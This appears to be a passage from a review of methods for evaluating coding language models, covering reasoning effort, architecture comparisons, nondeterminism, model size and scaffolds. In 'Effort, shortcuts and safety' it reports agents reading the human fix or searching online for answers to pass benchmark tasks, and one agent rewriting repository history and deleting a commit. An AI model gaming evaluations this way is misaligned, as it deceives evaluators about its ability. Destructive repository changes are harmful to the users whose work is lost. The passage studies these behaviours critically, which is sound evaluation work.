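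Whether the differences are significant also depends on how many tests the correction covers. Shaw compared all 66 pairs of configurations on each group of tasks, and after correction no difference between the three Claude versions was significant. That correction is strict for a question about three configurations. If it covered only the eight contrasts in the table, extended thinking's advantage on simple tasks would remain significant over prompted reasoning (0.0013 × 8 = 0.010), but not over standard generation (0.012 × 7 = 0.084).

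Prompted reasoning looks much better in Shaw's other results. On complex tasks, its mean density was 1.90, against 4.38 for the standard version and 4.06 for extended thinking, though the medians were almost identical, at 0.65 to 0.68. In the table's paired comparison, extended thinking is 16.9% lower than prompted reasoning, but its overall mean is more than twice as high. The paired comparison covers only 31 of the 40 complex tasks, so a few extreme files outside those pairs probably explain the discrepancy. In the statistical model that adjusts for the number of resources, prompted reasoning has the lowest rate of all twelve configurations, 27% below the standard version (p = 0.041).

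The same files support opposite conclusions about whether prompting helps, depending on the analysis. Extended thinking may make Claude Opus 4.6 slightly safer on small infrastructure files, but the study doesn't establish that or show which of the two kinds of reasoning is better.

Other research on prompted reasoning is also mixed. *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* (2025) reports that chain-of-thought prompting reduced the vulnerabilities that models introduced when requests were unclear or incomplete. Mahmud and colleagues asked four small models (at most 3 billion parameters) to explain each function in a few steps before writing it. In at least half of the functions whose explanation mentioned a safety check, the researchers' text search found no check in the code. The search was crude and may have missed some checks, and larger models may do better, but a reviewer shouldn't treat a stated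 precaution as evidence that it is in the code.

### Models that reason by default

Shaw's list of configurations gives the reasoning mode of GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as "none", which is almost certainly wrong for GPT-5. OpenAI's *GPT-5 New Params and Tools* says that reasoning effort defaults to medium if the developer doesn't specify it, and that the lowest setting, "minimal", uses few or no reasoning tokens. OpenAI didn't introduce a "none" setting until GPT-5.1.

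The GPT-5 row in the table therefore probably shows medium effort against high effort, which could explain why the differences are small. The label also affects comparisons between companies. On simple tasks, GPT-5 had a significantly lower density than Claude Opus 4.6 with prompted reasoning, even after correction. Readers who trusted the label would attribute this difference to the model, but GPT-5 was probably using its reasoning mode and Claude was not.

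The evidence on Gemini 3.1 Pro is less direct. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), a test of tool use, ran it at low, medium and high reasoning effort, none of which turns reasoning off. In describing the method, Shaw mentions no setting that would have turned it off. Shaw logged reasoning tokens for each request, and those counts could show whether both models were reasoning.

The default reasoning effort can change between model versions. GPT-5 defaults to medium, GPT-5.1 to none, and GPT-5.5 to medium again. A developer who upgraded from each of these to the next without specifying an effort level would have switched reasoning off and then on again, and might have attributed the change in results to the new model.

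### Whether reasoning makes results steadier

In their LeetCode study, Zhou and colleagues also tested whether reasoning models were steadier than others, using the gap between a model's pass rate and its pass^5. Because the gap tended to be wider for models with higher pass rates, they fitted a straight line to predict the gap from the pass rate and measured how far each model lay from that line.

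Among the four reasoning models, the gap was 4.4 points smaller than predicted for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.5 points smaller for o4-mini, but 1.7 points larger for QwQ-Plus and 3.0 points larger for Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking. These differences nearly cancel out, so their average was only 0.05 points from that of the other twelve models. When the researchers shuffled the labels "reasoning" and "standard" 10,000 times, 97% of the shuffles produced a difference at least this large (p = 0.97).

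With only four reasoning models, the test could easily have missed a true difference of two or three points. Their figures have a standard deviation of about 3.2 points, which gives their average a standard error of 1.6 points before counting any uncertainty about the other twelve models. Zhou and colleagues call the analysis severely underpowered and treat it as exploratory.

The models also had different output limits. Gemini 2.5 Flash could produce up to 4,096 tokens without thinking and 24,576 with it, including 8,192 for reasoning. With the detailed prompt, its pass rate rose from 53.8% to 71.6% when thinking was on, and the higher limit may explain some of that rise. The limit for o4-mini was 16,384, and the team could not control its temperature. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-Plus seem to have kept the default limit of 4,096.

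The "standard" group probably includes models that reasoned. It contains Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The paper's list of settings gives a reasoning budget only for the version of 2.5 Flash labelled as thinking, and it lists no setting that turned reasoning off for the others. Under the paper's method, moving Gemini 3.1 Pro to the reasoning group would make the reasoning models' gap about a point smaller than the others'. Moving all three would make it about a point larger, because Gemini 2.5 Flash has an unusually wide gap for its pass rate. The test can't detect a one-point difference, but the near-zero difference between the groups depends on how the models are labelled.

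Rabanser and colleagues, in their study of web research and customer-service tasks, found that reasoning models were generally more reliable than models without reasoning, although their reliability improved less than their accuracy. This doesn't contradict Zhou and colleagues, who removed the effect of the pass rate before comparing the groups. Without that adjustment, the LeetCode results also favour reasoning models:

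| Average over both prompts | Four reasoning models | Twelve other models |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 79% | 56% |
| Problems solved in all five runs | 66% | 46% |

A user would get more dependable results from the reasoning models, but only by about as much as their higher pass rates predict.

The Princeton team's reliability score also includes robustness and the quality of a model's stated confidence, which the LeetCode study didn't measure. Some of the score's components tend to rise with accuracy. Only the non-reasoning models ran at temperature zero, which should have made them look steadier, so temperature is unlikely to explain the reasoning models' advantage. Age might explain it, because the 15 models include several from 2024, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, and newer models differ from these in much more than reasoning. Only GPT-5.2 is listed under two reasoning settings.

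Reasoning had mixed effects on consistency in studies that switched it on and off in the same model on other kinds of task. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) tested whether agents obey malicious instructions planted in their data. For most of the models, two runs of the same task agreed 90% to 99% of the time without reasoning and 65% to 94% of the time with it. In *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, Claude Opus 4.6 with thinking was the most consistent model relative to its accuracy.

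### More reasoning on the same coding model

Turning reasoning on or off in the same model often has little effect on its performance on technical tasks. In *CT0*, alias3-max solved 97 of 171 cybersecurity subtasks with reasoning and 96 without, and Mistral Large 4 solved 93 either way, even though the output limit was twice as high with reasoning.

The effect of reasoning can also depend on the scaffold. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) ran Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 45 tasks, twice with reasoning and twice without. Switching reasoning off lowered the pass rate from 51% to 40% in the mini-SWE-agent scaffold but made little difference in Claude Code and OpenCode. The 11-point drop amounts to only about five tasks, so a larger test is needed to confirm the difference between scaffolds.

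The effect of reasoning effort varies with the task. *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (2025) gave OpenAI's o3-mini 100 programming tasks at low, medium and high effort and found a minimal effect on correctness. *SWE-Test* (2026), which asks agents to find vulnerabilities by predicting inputs, ran GLM-5.1 at the same three levels. When the agent received feedback on its attempts, the pass rate rose from 25.0% to 28.3% and then 38.3%. Without feedback, it was 6.7%, 3.3% and 18.3%. Medium effort had two fewer passes than low effort in 60 trials, which is too small a difference to show that it is worse.

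*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments, which varied the effort of eight models while keeping the tasks, prompts and scaffold fixed. Two of its benchmarks involve agents: Terminal-Bench, where agents work at the command line, and SWE-bench Pro.

Models often solved more tasks in total at higher effort, but they also failed some that they had solved at a lower level. On Terminal-Bench, raising GPT-5.6 Sol's effort from high to xhigh led it to solve five tasks it had previously failed and fail eight it had previously solved, so its total fell from 76 to 73 out of 89.

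Chance could easily produce this apparent decline with more reasoning. McNemar's test on the eight losses and five gains gives a p-value of 0.58. In Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment, the standard deviation between runs was typically 1.5 points on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. That corresponds to an average p(1 − p) of about 0.11, where p is the probability of solving a given task. With that much variation, two runs of the same configuration on 89 tasks would differ by about ten losses and ten gains. Sun and colleagues ran each agentic task only once per reasoning level. In a further experiment with four runs on another benchmark, they found such reversals about as often as chance would predict.

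The extra cost of more reasoning is much clearer. On SWE-bench Pro tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every level, the average cost rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at xhigh, and the number of model calls rose from 14.7 to 28.4. Switching reasoning off did not always save money. On one set of tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna cost 4.58 times as much with no reasoning as at low effort, because it made 21.5 calls instead of 5.4 and had to process the growing history again at each call.

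### Effort, shortcuts and safety

The most worrying effect of higher effort in Sun and colleagues' experiments is that GPT-5.6 Sol read the human fix more often. The original SWE-bench Pro environment includes the project's history, which can contain that fix. The model read it on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at xhigh.

The researchers then removed the history and blocked most of the internet. The model still tried to look up answers online on 9.1% of tasks at low effort and 68.2% at xhigh. With these changes, its success rate at xhigh fell from 77.3% to 59.1%, and success rates at the highest effort fell for all eight models (p = 0.008).

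The percentages for GPT-5.6 Sol are all consistent with a set of 44 tasks. With so few tasks, the exact rates are uncertain, but a rise from about 7 tasks to 33 is too large to be chance. Its success rate may have fallen partly because it lost legitimate uses of the internet. Whether reading the history breaks a rule depends on the instructions, but either way, an evaluator who compared effort levels in the original environment would have credited reasoning with some success that came from copying.

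Higher effort also led agents to check their work more, but this didn't always help. Between its lowest and highest effort, Claude Sonnet 5's average number of checking steps rose from 6.6 to 12.3 on tasks it passed at both levels, and from 4.3 to 5.5 on tasks it failed at both. In a Terminal-Bench task about removing secrets from a code repository, GLM-5.2 checked more at maximum effort than at a lower level, but it also rewrote the repository's history and deleted a commit it should have kept. The lower-effort run passed. This is one run of one task, so it shows only that extra checking doesn't rule out a destructive mistake.

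More effort can also lead an agent to make bolder changes. In *AI4AI-Bench* (2026), agents tried to improve a program that trains AI models. At the lowest effort level, 8% of submissions changed the learning algorithm itself, compared with 64% at the highest. The higher levels also produced fewer useless submissions: of the 19 that scored zero, 12 came from the two lowest levels and two from the two highest.

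There is little evidence on how effort affects code security. Shaw's two GPT-5 configurations come closest to a test, and neither of the differences between them was significant. Wang and colleagues report that reasoning models introduce vulnerabilities about as often as other models, unless the prompt tells them to consider security. *Beyond Passing Tests* cites a result in which o4-mini wrote secure code more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet without reasoning, but these are different models from different companies. The review found independent evidence about reasoning and code quality only for security, and no studies of how effort affects readability, maintainability or efficiency.

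### Isolating the reasoning mode

A clean test runs the same version of one model in both modes, on the same tasks and with the same prompt, scaffold and provider. The temperature should also be the same, which may mean running the non-reasoning mode at the setting the reasoning mode requires.

The evaluator should then confirm that the setting had an effect. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* checked that its five effort levels produced five distinct requests to the model's provider. This check catches a scaffold that ignores the setting. But distinct requests can lead to equal amounts of reasoning, as the robotics study found, so the evaluator also needs the number of reasoning tokens in each run. OpenAI returns this number with every response. If the counts hardly differ between two settings, equal scores are no evidence about whether more reasoning helps.

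Tasks used to compare reasoning modes must leave room for improvement. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, Opus 5 got the same score at every effort level on both tasks. The researchers had picked one of them, a drawing program, because the model had passed only 29 of 31 checks. Both failures turned out to be caused by faults in the checks, and after these were repaired, the model passed all 31 at every effort level.

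Evaluators need to run each task several times at each setting to measure consistency and to see how many tasks change from pass to fail by chance. If two low-effort runs differ on as many tasks as a low-effort run and a high-effort run do, evaluators can't attribute the changes from pass to fail to effort.

The evaluator should report results under equal limits on output tokens, time and steps, set high enough that few runs reach them. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, a model that spends 3,500 on reasoning has fewer than 600 left for its code. On SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 28.4 model calls at xhigh effort and 14.7 at low effort, so a limit of 25 calls would have hurt it much more at xhigh. The evaluator should also report the share of runs that hit a limit in each mode, since those failures reflect the limit more than the quality of the code.

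A reasoning mode can still cost far more under equal limits, so a second comparison should hold cost equal. Suppose a low-effort run costs $0.30 and succeeds 60% of the time, and a high-effort run costs $1.20 and succeeds 75% of the time. A user can buy four low-effort runs for the price of one high-effort run. The chance that at least one of the four succeeds is anywhere from 60% to 97%, depending on how the model's success rate varies across tasks, so the evaluator has to measure it with repeated runs.

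Token counts should also include failed runs, because a setting that uses few tokens per run can use many per solved task if it often fails. In one *ScrambleToolBench* comparison, low effort used 13,274 tokens per solved task, medium 9,741 and high 11,652.

As with pass@k, extra attempts help only if the user can tell which one worked. Sun and colleagues tested a strategy that starts at the lowest effort and moves up a level only when a correctness check fails. It solved at least as many tasks as always using the highest effort, on every model and benchmark, and cost less for most of the commercial models. But users doing ordinary work don't have a benchmark's hidden tests. Without a good check, the user in the example is better off with one high-effort run, which is right 75% of the time, than with one low-effort run, which is right 60% of the time.

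An equal-cost comparison must also count the harm from every attempt. If each low-effort run has a 1% chance of deleting something important, four runs have a 3.9% chance, unless each run works on its own disposable copy.

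## Comparing model architectures

An evaluator can't switch a model's architecture, so testing the effect of architecture takes two models, which nearly always differ in other ways as well. The effect of a reasoning mode is easier to isolate because users can switch the mode on and off in a single model.

### What "architecture" can mean

Researchers use the word for several properties of a model:

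- How much of the network works on each token: all of it in a dense model, or only a few experts in a mixture-of-experts model.
- The order in which the model writes. An autoregressive model writes from left to right, usually one token at a time, and can't revise a token within the same response. A diffusion model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several steps, in a flexible order.
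- How the model uses earlier text. Attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, which becomes expensive in long texts. A recurrent layer keeps a summary of fixed size and updates it with each token. Hybrid models combine the two.
- Size, meaning the number of parameters.

*Exploring the Potential of Diffusion Large Language Models in Code Generation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how a typical diffusion model works. At each step it predicts a token for every blank, keeps some of the predictions and turns the rest back into blanks. Filling several blanks at once could save time, and the model, like a programmer, doesn't have to write code strictly from top to bottom. All the open models in the study rely on attention, so the study provides no evidence about recurrent hybrids.

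Zhou and colleagues also use the term "architecture" to cover reasoning training, although two of the models they compare, Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without thinking, are the same network.

### Large gaps without any difference in architecture

DeepSWE-preview is Qwen3-32B with extra training for coding agents. The two have the same architecture and size, so neither explains the differences in their scores. Bjarnason and colleagues ran both on SWE-bench Verified in R2E-Gym, the scaffold used to train DeepSWE-preview. At the temperatures their developers suggest, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the tasks and Qwen3-32B solved 23.9%. At temperature zero, Qwen3-32B did better, solving 22.3% to DeepSWE-preview's 19.2%.

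Two models with different architectures usually also differ in these respects, and in their original training data, size and the way a provider serves them. With closed models, outsiders often can't list the differences. Mercury-Coder-Small, a commercial diffusion model from Inception Labs, scored 79.1% on MBPP+, a set of short Python problems with extra tests. The best autoregressive model in Li and colleagues' study scored 73.3%. Inception Labs has not published Mercury's size, training data or tuning, so the researchers don't attribute its lead to any one factor, and they leave it out of their main comparison. Their abstract still uses these two scores to illustrate how well diffusion models can do. Among the open models, the best autoregressive one scored higher on MBPP+ than the best diffusion one, 73.3% to 70.1%.

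### Sixteen models from five families

A study can try to average out such differences by testing many models. Zhou and colleagues tested 16, but from only five families: five models from Google, four from Qwen, three from OpenAI, and two each from Anthropic and DeepSeek. Models from one developer probably share training data, tuning methods and servers, so they may behave alike for reasons unrelated to architecture.

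Survey statisticians have a formula for this problem:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of models, ρ is the correlation between models in the same family, and m is the average family size, with each family weighted by its number of models. For this study, m is (5² + 4² + 3² + 2² + 2²)/16, or about 3.6. With a correlation of 0.5, the 16 models would provide about as much evidence as seven unrelated ones. If models in the same family behaved identically, the 16 would provide about as much as four. The true correlation is unknown. It matters for general claims, such as that small models are steadier, but not for comparing two particular models.

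One remedy is to compare models within each family and count how many families show a difference in the same direction. With five families, even a unanimous result would be weak evidence. If the feature had no effect, all five differences would still be in the same direction with a probability of 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6.25%, which is above the usual 5% significance threshold.

Models from different developers can also be related. Bjarnason and colleagues found more than 300 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-32B on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Dream, one of the diffusion families in Li and colleagues' study, began as an autoregressive model that its developers retrained.

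### Dense and mixture-of-experts siblings

DeepSeek has released both kinds of coding model. The first DeepSeek-Coder models are dense, with 6.7 billion or 33 billion parameters. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite is a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, of which it uses 2.4 billion for each token. Fan, Heng and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-DiffCoder*, list scores for all three, both as base models and after instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests:

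| | 6.7B dense | 33B dense | V2-Lite (mixture-of-experts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, base | 47.6% | 54.9% | 40.9% |
| HumanEval, tuned | 74.4% | 81.1% | 81.1% |
| MBPP, base | 70.2% | 74.2% | 71.9% |
| MBPP, tuned | 74.9% | 80.4% | 82.8% |
| BigCodeBench, tuned | 43.8% | 51.1% | 47.6% |
| LiveCodeBench, tuned | 9.6% | 14.5% | 14.2% |

On HumanEval, the base version of V2-Lite trails both dense models, the large one by 14 points. Among the tuned models, V2-Lite ties with the large one and leads the small one by almost seven points. Someone who compared only the base models would therefore conclude that the mixture-of-experts design was worse at these problems, which the tuned results do not support.

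The comparison shows that a mixture-of-experts model can roughly match a dense one while using about a fourteenth as many parameters per token. But V2-Lite also belongs to a later generation than the dense models and was trained on different data, so we can't tell from these results how the two designs would compare after the same training.

"The same size" is also ambiguous. For a fair comparison with V2-Lite, a dense model could have 16 billion parameters, which would take about as much memory, or 2.4 billion, which would take about as much computation per token.

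The LLaDA family of diffusion models includes two with similar total sizes: a dense model with 8 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion, which uses 1 billion at a time. In Fan and colleagues' table, the mixture-of-experts model leads by 61.6% to 49.4% on HumanEval and by 70.0% to 41.0% on MBPP. But Li and colleagues measured the dense model at 59.3% on MBPP, which would shrink the MBPP gap from 29 points to about 11. This pair isn't matched on training data either.

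The table gives one score for each model on each benchmark and doesn't report how much scores vary between runs, so it can't show whether dense or mixture-of-experts models are more consistent.

### Diffusion and autoregressive models

Fan and colleagues ran a much better controlled comparison of diffusion with autoregressive writing. They took a partly trained copy of Seed-Coder, an autoregressive model with 8 billion parameters, and trained it further on 1.3 trillion tokens with a diffusion objective. They then tuned it on Seed-Coder's instruction data. The resulting model, Stable-DiffCoder, writes blocks of four tokens from left to right and uses diffusion within each block.

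| Tuned models | Seed-Coder (autoregressive) | Stable-DiffCoder (diffusion) |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 84.8% | 86.6% |
| HumanEval+ (more tests) | 78.7% | 82.3% |
| MBPP | 85.2% | 85.7% |
| MBPP+ | 71.2% | 72.8% |
| BigCodeBench | 53.3% | 54.8% |
| LiveCodeBench | 24.7% | 23.5% |

The diffusion model leads on five of the six benchmarks, but by small margins. Its lead on HumanEval is three problems out of 164. Wang's rule is that the standard error of the difference between two models' scores on the same problems is close to the standard error of one model's score. By that rule, a lead would have to be about 5 points on HumanEval, 6 on HumanEval+ and 3 on BigCodeBench, which has 1,140 tasks, to be statistically significant. The diffusion model's leads on these three benchmarks are all smaller than that.

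The base models differ more on HumanEval problems translated into other programming languages. Stable-DiffCoder scores 16.5 points higher in C# and 10.5 points higher in PHP, but 4.5 points lower in JavaScript. Fan and colleagues suggest that diffusion training helps with languages that are rare in the data, because the model sees each example many times with different parts blanked out. The gains in C# and PHP are probably too large to be chance, but this explanation is untested.

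The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the team used a reduced sample of Seed-Coder's later training data and adapted the training procedure to diffusion. Stable-DiffCoder also acquired much of its knowledge through autoregressive training. In the team's experiments on a smaller model, training on new material autoregressively before switching to diffusion worked better than using diffusion from the start with the same amount of computation. The results suggest only that a diffusion stage may improve an autoregressive model, not that diffusion models write better code.

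Li and colleagues compared seven diffusion models with four autoregressive ones, but they don't claim to have measured "a controlled effect of architecture alone". On LiveCodeBench, which uses recent competition problems, the best open diffusion model solved 19.6%, while the autoregressive Qwen3-8B solved 24.9%. Differences among the diffusion models were often larger than the differences between the two architectures. Dream-Coder, a version of Dream adapted for code, beat Dream by 19.5 points on HumanEval, roughly ten times Stable-DiffCoder's lead over Seed-Coder.

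Diffusion models also have settings that autoregressive models lack, such as the number of blanks to start with and the number of steps for filling them. These settings may be one reason the two papers rank some models differently. On HumanEval, Fan and colleagues found Dream-Coder ahead of the autoregressive DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, at 82.9% against 74.4%. Li and colleagues found Dream-Coder slightly behind, at 76.2% against 77.4%.

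Li and colleagues also report that diffusion models handled an increase in input length from about 1,000 to 8,000 tokens better than an autoregressive model did. However, the autoregressive model was Llama 2, from July 2023, while the diffusion models date from 2025. The researchers note that they did not match the models' training or the input lengths they were built for.

Of these coding comparisons, only Li and colleagues' involved repeated runs. They ran each model five times and reported the standard deviation of its total score. This isn't a measure of consistency on individual tasks, but it allows a rough estimate. If p is the chance of solving a task and N is the number of tasks, then

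average p(1 − p) = N × (standard deviation)²

pass^2 = pass rate − average p(1 − p)

On HumanEval, the diffusion model LLaDA-8B scored 47.0% with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, which implies a pass^2 of about 45%. The autoregressive CodeLlama scored 41.5% with a standard deviation of 1.6 points, which implies about 37%. LLaDA's pass^2 is slightly closer to its pass rate, but a standard deviation from five runs is uncertain by about a third, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Several other models of both kinds had a standard deviation of 0.0, probably because their settings turned off random sampling.

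*Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a stricter experiment that trained one model of each kind on the same data, with the same computing budget and hardware. The experiment examined how the models learn and how well they write. According to the paper's introduction, such controlled comparisons are scarce.

### Why identical requests differ at temperature zero

A model's answers can vary even when the software always picks the most likely token. A common explanation is that a graphics chip does many calculations in parallel and they finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, argued in 2025 that this is rarely the main cause. According to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a summary of its work on OpenAI's forum, most individual operations give exactly the same result when repeated. The variation arises in the following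 way:

1. Computers round numbers as they add them, so a total can depend on the order of addition. In the summary's example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in the rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.
2. A server handles requests from several users together in a batch. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is.
3. The software splits long sums into parts differently for different batch sizes, which changes the order of addition. The same request can therefore produce slightly different scores for the possible next tokens.
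4. If the two best tokens are almost tied, this small change can swap them.
5. Every later token depends on the earlier ones, so the rest of the answer can change too, as in the two Qwen3-32B runs that diverged at a search command.

Willison (2025) quotes the Lab's conclusion that nearly all hosted models behave this way mainly because server load varies. The effect also occurs on ordinary processors.

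Mixture-of-experts models have another possible source of variation. The router also picks experts by comparing scores, so when two experts are almost tied, a rounding difference can send a token to a different one. That expert has different parameters, so the result may change by much more than the original rounding error. However, Qwen3-32B is dense and still varied at temperature zero in Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment, so the problem can occur without expert routing.

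### What a fixed order of addition costs

Thinking Machines Lab's solution was to rewrite the main operations so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for running models, built on this work. They tested Qwen3-8B, a dense model, 50 times under different batching conditions. In normal mode, a single prompt produced three or four different outputs, and one test with longer prompts produced 18. With the fixed order, every test produced one output.

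The fixed order made SGLang 34% slower on average, versus the 61.5% slowdown that Thinking Machines Lab had reported. The 34% average covers only the two faster of three versions of the attention software, and the third slowed by 45% to 55%. In September 2025 the method did not yet support mixture-of-experts models or models split across more than two chips, which excluded many of the largest models.

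Even with a fixed order, two runs of a coding agent can differ because a tool may return a different result or take longer to respond. Identical outputs also don't make a model reliable, because a small change to the prompt could still lead it to take different steps.

Fixed computation is more useful for evaluation when the temperature is above zero. SGLang can give each request a seed, a number that determines the random choices. An evaluator can run a task with five different seeds to measure consistency, then reproduce any failed response exactly to find out what went wrong.

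### Size and consistency

Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because they have fewer ways to solve a problem. Calibration, robustness and safety generally improved with size, and larger models were more reliable overall.

"Size" in this study means a product tier, since the developers don't publish parameter counts for most of the models. The "efficient" tier has five models and the "frontier" tier has four. Google has two efficient models and no frontier models, so comparing the tiers partly means comparing companies. The study ran the models without reasoning modes at temperature zero, where the variation comes from sources such as server load. A small model may therefore look steadier partly because of how its provider batches requests.

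Consistent failure is another possible explanation, and Zhou and colleagues' LeetCode results help test it on code. The table compares the "lightweight" and "flagship" models of four families, with results averaged over both prompts. Outcome consistency is calculated from the reported variances.

| | Pass rate | Outcome consistency | Solved in all five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 59% | 0.84 | 48.5% |
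| GPT-4.1 | 59% | 0.83 | 48.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41% | 0.91 | 34.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52% | 0.90 | 45.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 66% | 0.79 | 51.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86% | 0.85 | 74.5% |
| Qwen-Turbo | 33% | 0.96 | 30.0% |
| Qwen-Plus | 62% | 0.81 | 51.5% |

The smaller model has the higher outcome consistency in three of the four families, much as Rabanser and colleagues found. But in the OpenAI and Anthropic pairs, the lead is only about 0.01, and which model leads depends on the prompt. Qwen-Turbo leads Qwen-Plus by a large margin, but it also fails far more problems, many of them consistently. The larger model solves more problems in all five runs in every family except OpenAI's, where the two are practically tied.

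Comparing models with similar pass rates is fairer, because consistent failure raises their consistency scores by similar amounts. The two OpenAI models are equally consistent. Qwen-Max, which the researchers label "large", has a pass rate of 30.5%, close to Qwen-Turbo's, but a lower outcome consistency of 0.91. This gives some support to the idea that smaller models are more consistent, but it comes from a single pair.

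On SWE-bench Verified, the larger of two models solved tasks more consistently. Devstral-2, with 123 billion parameters, solved 63.5% of tasks in an average run and 49.1% in all five runs. DeepSWE-preview, with 32 billion, solved 34.4% and 15.5%. The rate for all five runs was therefore 77% of the average rate for Devstral-2 and 45% for DeepSWE-preview. But the models come from different developers and ran with different scaffolds and temperatures, so size may not be the reason.

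## The scaffold, the provider and the test machine

An evaluator can easily change the scaffold, the provider or the machine that runs the tests, but not the model's architecture. Changing any of these three can change the score, even if the model stays the same.

### How much the scaffold changes a score

Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, found that switching the scaffold changed scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 points for Kimi K2 Thinking. Scores from full runs on this benchmark typically have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain gaps that large. Epoch AI also significantly upgraded its own scaffold in February 2026, according to its results page, *SWE-bench Verified*, so scores from before and after that date may not be comparable.

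Complete scaffolds differ in dozens of ways, which makes it hard to say what caused a gap. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, instead kept one scaffold and switched a package of features on and off. Without the package, the model saw the whole conversation at every step, and the run stopped when the conversation filled the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can take in. With the package, the scaffold began shortening old tool results once the text reached half the window. Lewis ran Qwen3.6-35B-A3B once in each version on 169 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and repeated this with three sizes of window:

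| Context window | Tasks solved without the package | Tasks solved with it |
|---|---|---|
| 20,480 tokens | 43 | 72 |
| 43,008 tokens | 76 | 87 |
| 262,144 tokens | 102 | 101 |

Other papers quote the rise from 43 to 72, but it comes from a very small context window, and the benefit disappears when the window is large. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka say the experiment changed only how the scaffold managed context, but the new scaffold also told the model to try something else when it repeated itself, and corrected or blocked certain commands. The study can't separate these effects. The gain is also less certain than it looks, because tasks from the same project tend to succeed or fail together. When Lewis grouped the tasks by project and corrected for multiple tests, the increase in solved tasks was no longer statistically significant.

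Three other models also improved in the small window, by different amounts. Qwen3.8 solved ten more tasks than Devstral without the package (32 to 22), but only one more with it (54 to 53).

In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied the parts of a scaffold more systematically. They built their own scaffold and varied three components: whether the model keeps a written plan, which tools it can use, and how the scaffold shortens the conversation. They tested four models, three of them different sizes of Nemotron-3, on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks.

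The effects depended on the model. Planning helped weaker models last long enough to attempt an edit, so they solved more tasks at a higher cost. For stronger models, it mainly cut redundant checks after an edit, which saved money and hardly changed the pass rate. Ready-made tools for reading, searching and editing files helped models that were poor at writing shell commands, while models that were good at writing them did as well with a shell alone and cost less. Shortening the conversation mattered most in small context windows, as in Lewis's study, mainly because it stopped runs from ending early.

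*HarnessTax* (2026) compared finished products rather than components. According to Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, it paired seven models with Claude Code, Codex CLI and pi, and found that the scaffold affected cost far more than success. It sampled 30 tasks from each of two benchmarks and ran each task three times.

Unlike these designs, *What Does a Harness Buy?* shows whether changing the scaffold matters more than running the same scaffold again. It ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and repeated many of the runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, two runs with the same setup typically had different outcomes on 13% of tasks. Two runs with different scaffolds also differed on 13%, while two runs with different models differed on 26%.

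No scaffold was best for every model. On a larger set of 445 tasks, the study made twelve comparisons, each between two scaffolds running the same model, and ruled out a gap of more than 5 points in eight of them. The largest exception was Qwen3.8-27B, which did 8 to 9 points worse in OpenCode. This may be partly because OpenCode doesn't ask a model to continue when a reply reaches the output limit. Reaching the limit ended 34 of its runs, and 33 of them failed.

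### Why the estimates disagree

The studies changed different things. Lewis compared a scaffold that stops when the context window is full with one that frees space, using a window small enough to fill often. Claude Code and OpenCode both compact the conversation automatically, so swapping one for the other rarely changes whether a run stops when the window fills.

They also tested different models on tasks of different difficulty. Epoch found that the scaffold matters more for weaker models, which fits the results from Fan and colleagues. By contrast, the best pairing in *HarnessTax* solved 97.8% of its attempts on one of the two benchmarks, so a better scaffold could have added about two points at most.

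Another reason is how each study summarises its results. "Up to 15 points" is the largest gap found, and random variation between runs would produce some gap between the best and worst of several scaffolds even if they were all equally good. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best and worst of three equally good scaffolds would differ by about 2.5 points on average after one run each. On the 45 hard tasks, where runs vary more, they would differ by about 6 points.

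*What Does a Harness Buy?* shows how misleading one run can be. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, the three scaffolds were within 0.2 points of each other in the first run. In the second, mini-SWE-agent was 3.4 points behind OpenCode, a statistically significant gap after correction. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

An incomplete adapter, the code that connects a scaffold to a benchmark, can produce much larger gaps. The same paper cites a study in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a complete one. Someone who saw only the first score would have blamed the scaffold for a fault in the adapter.

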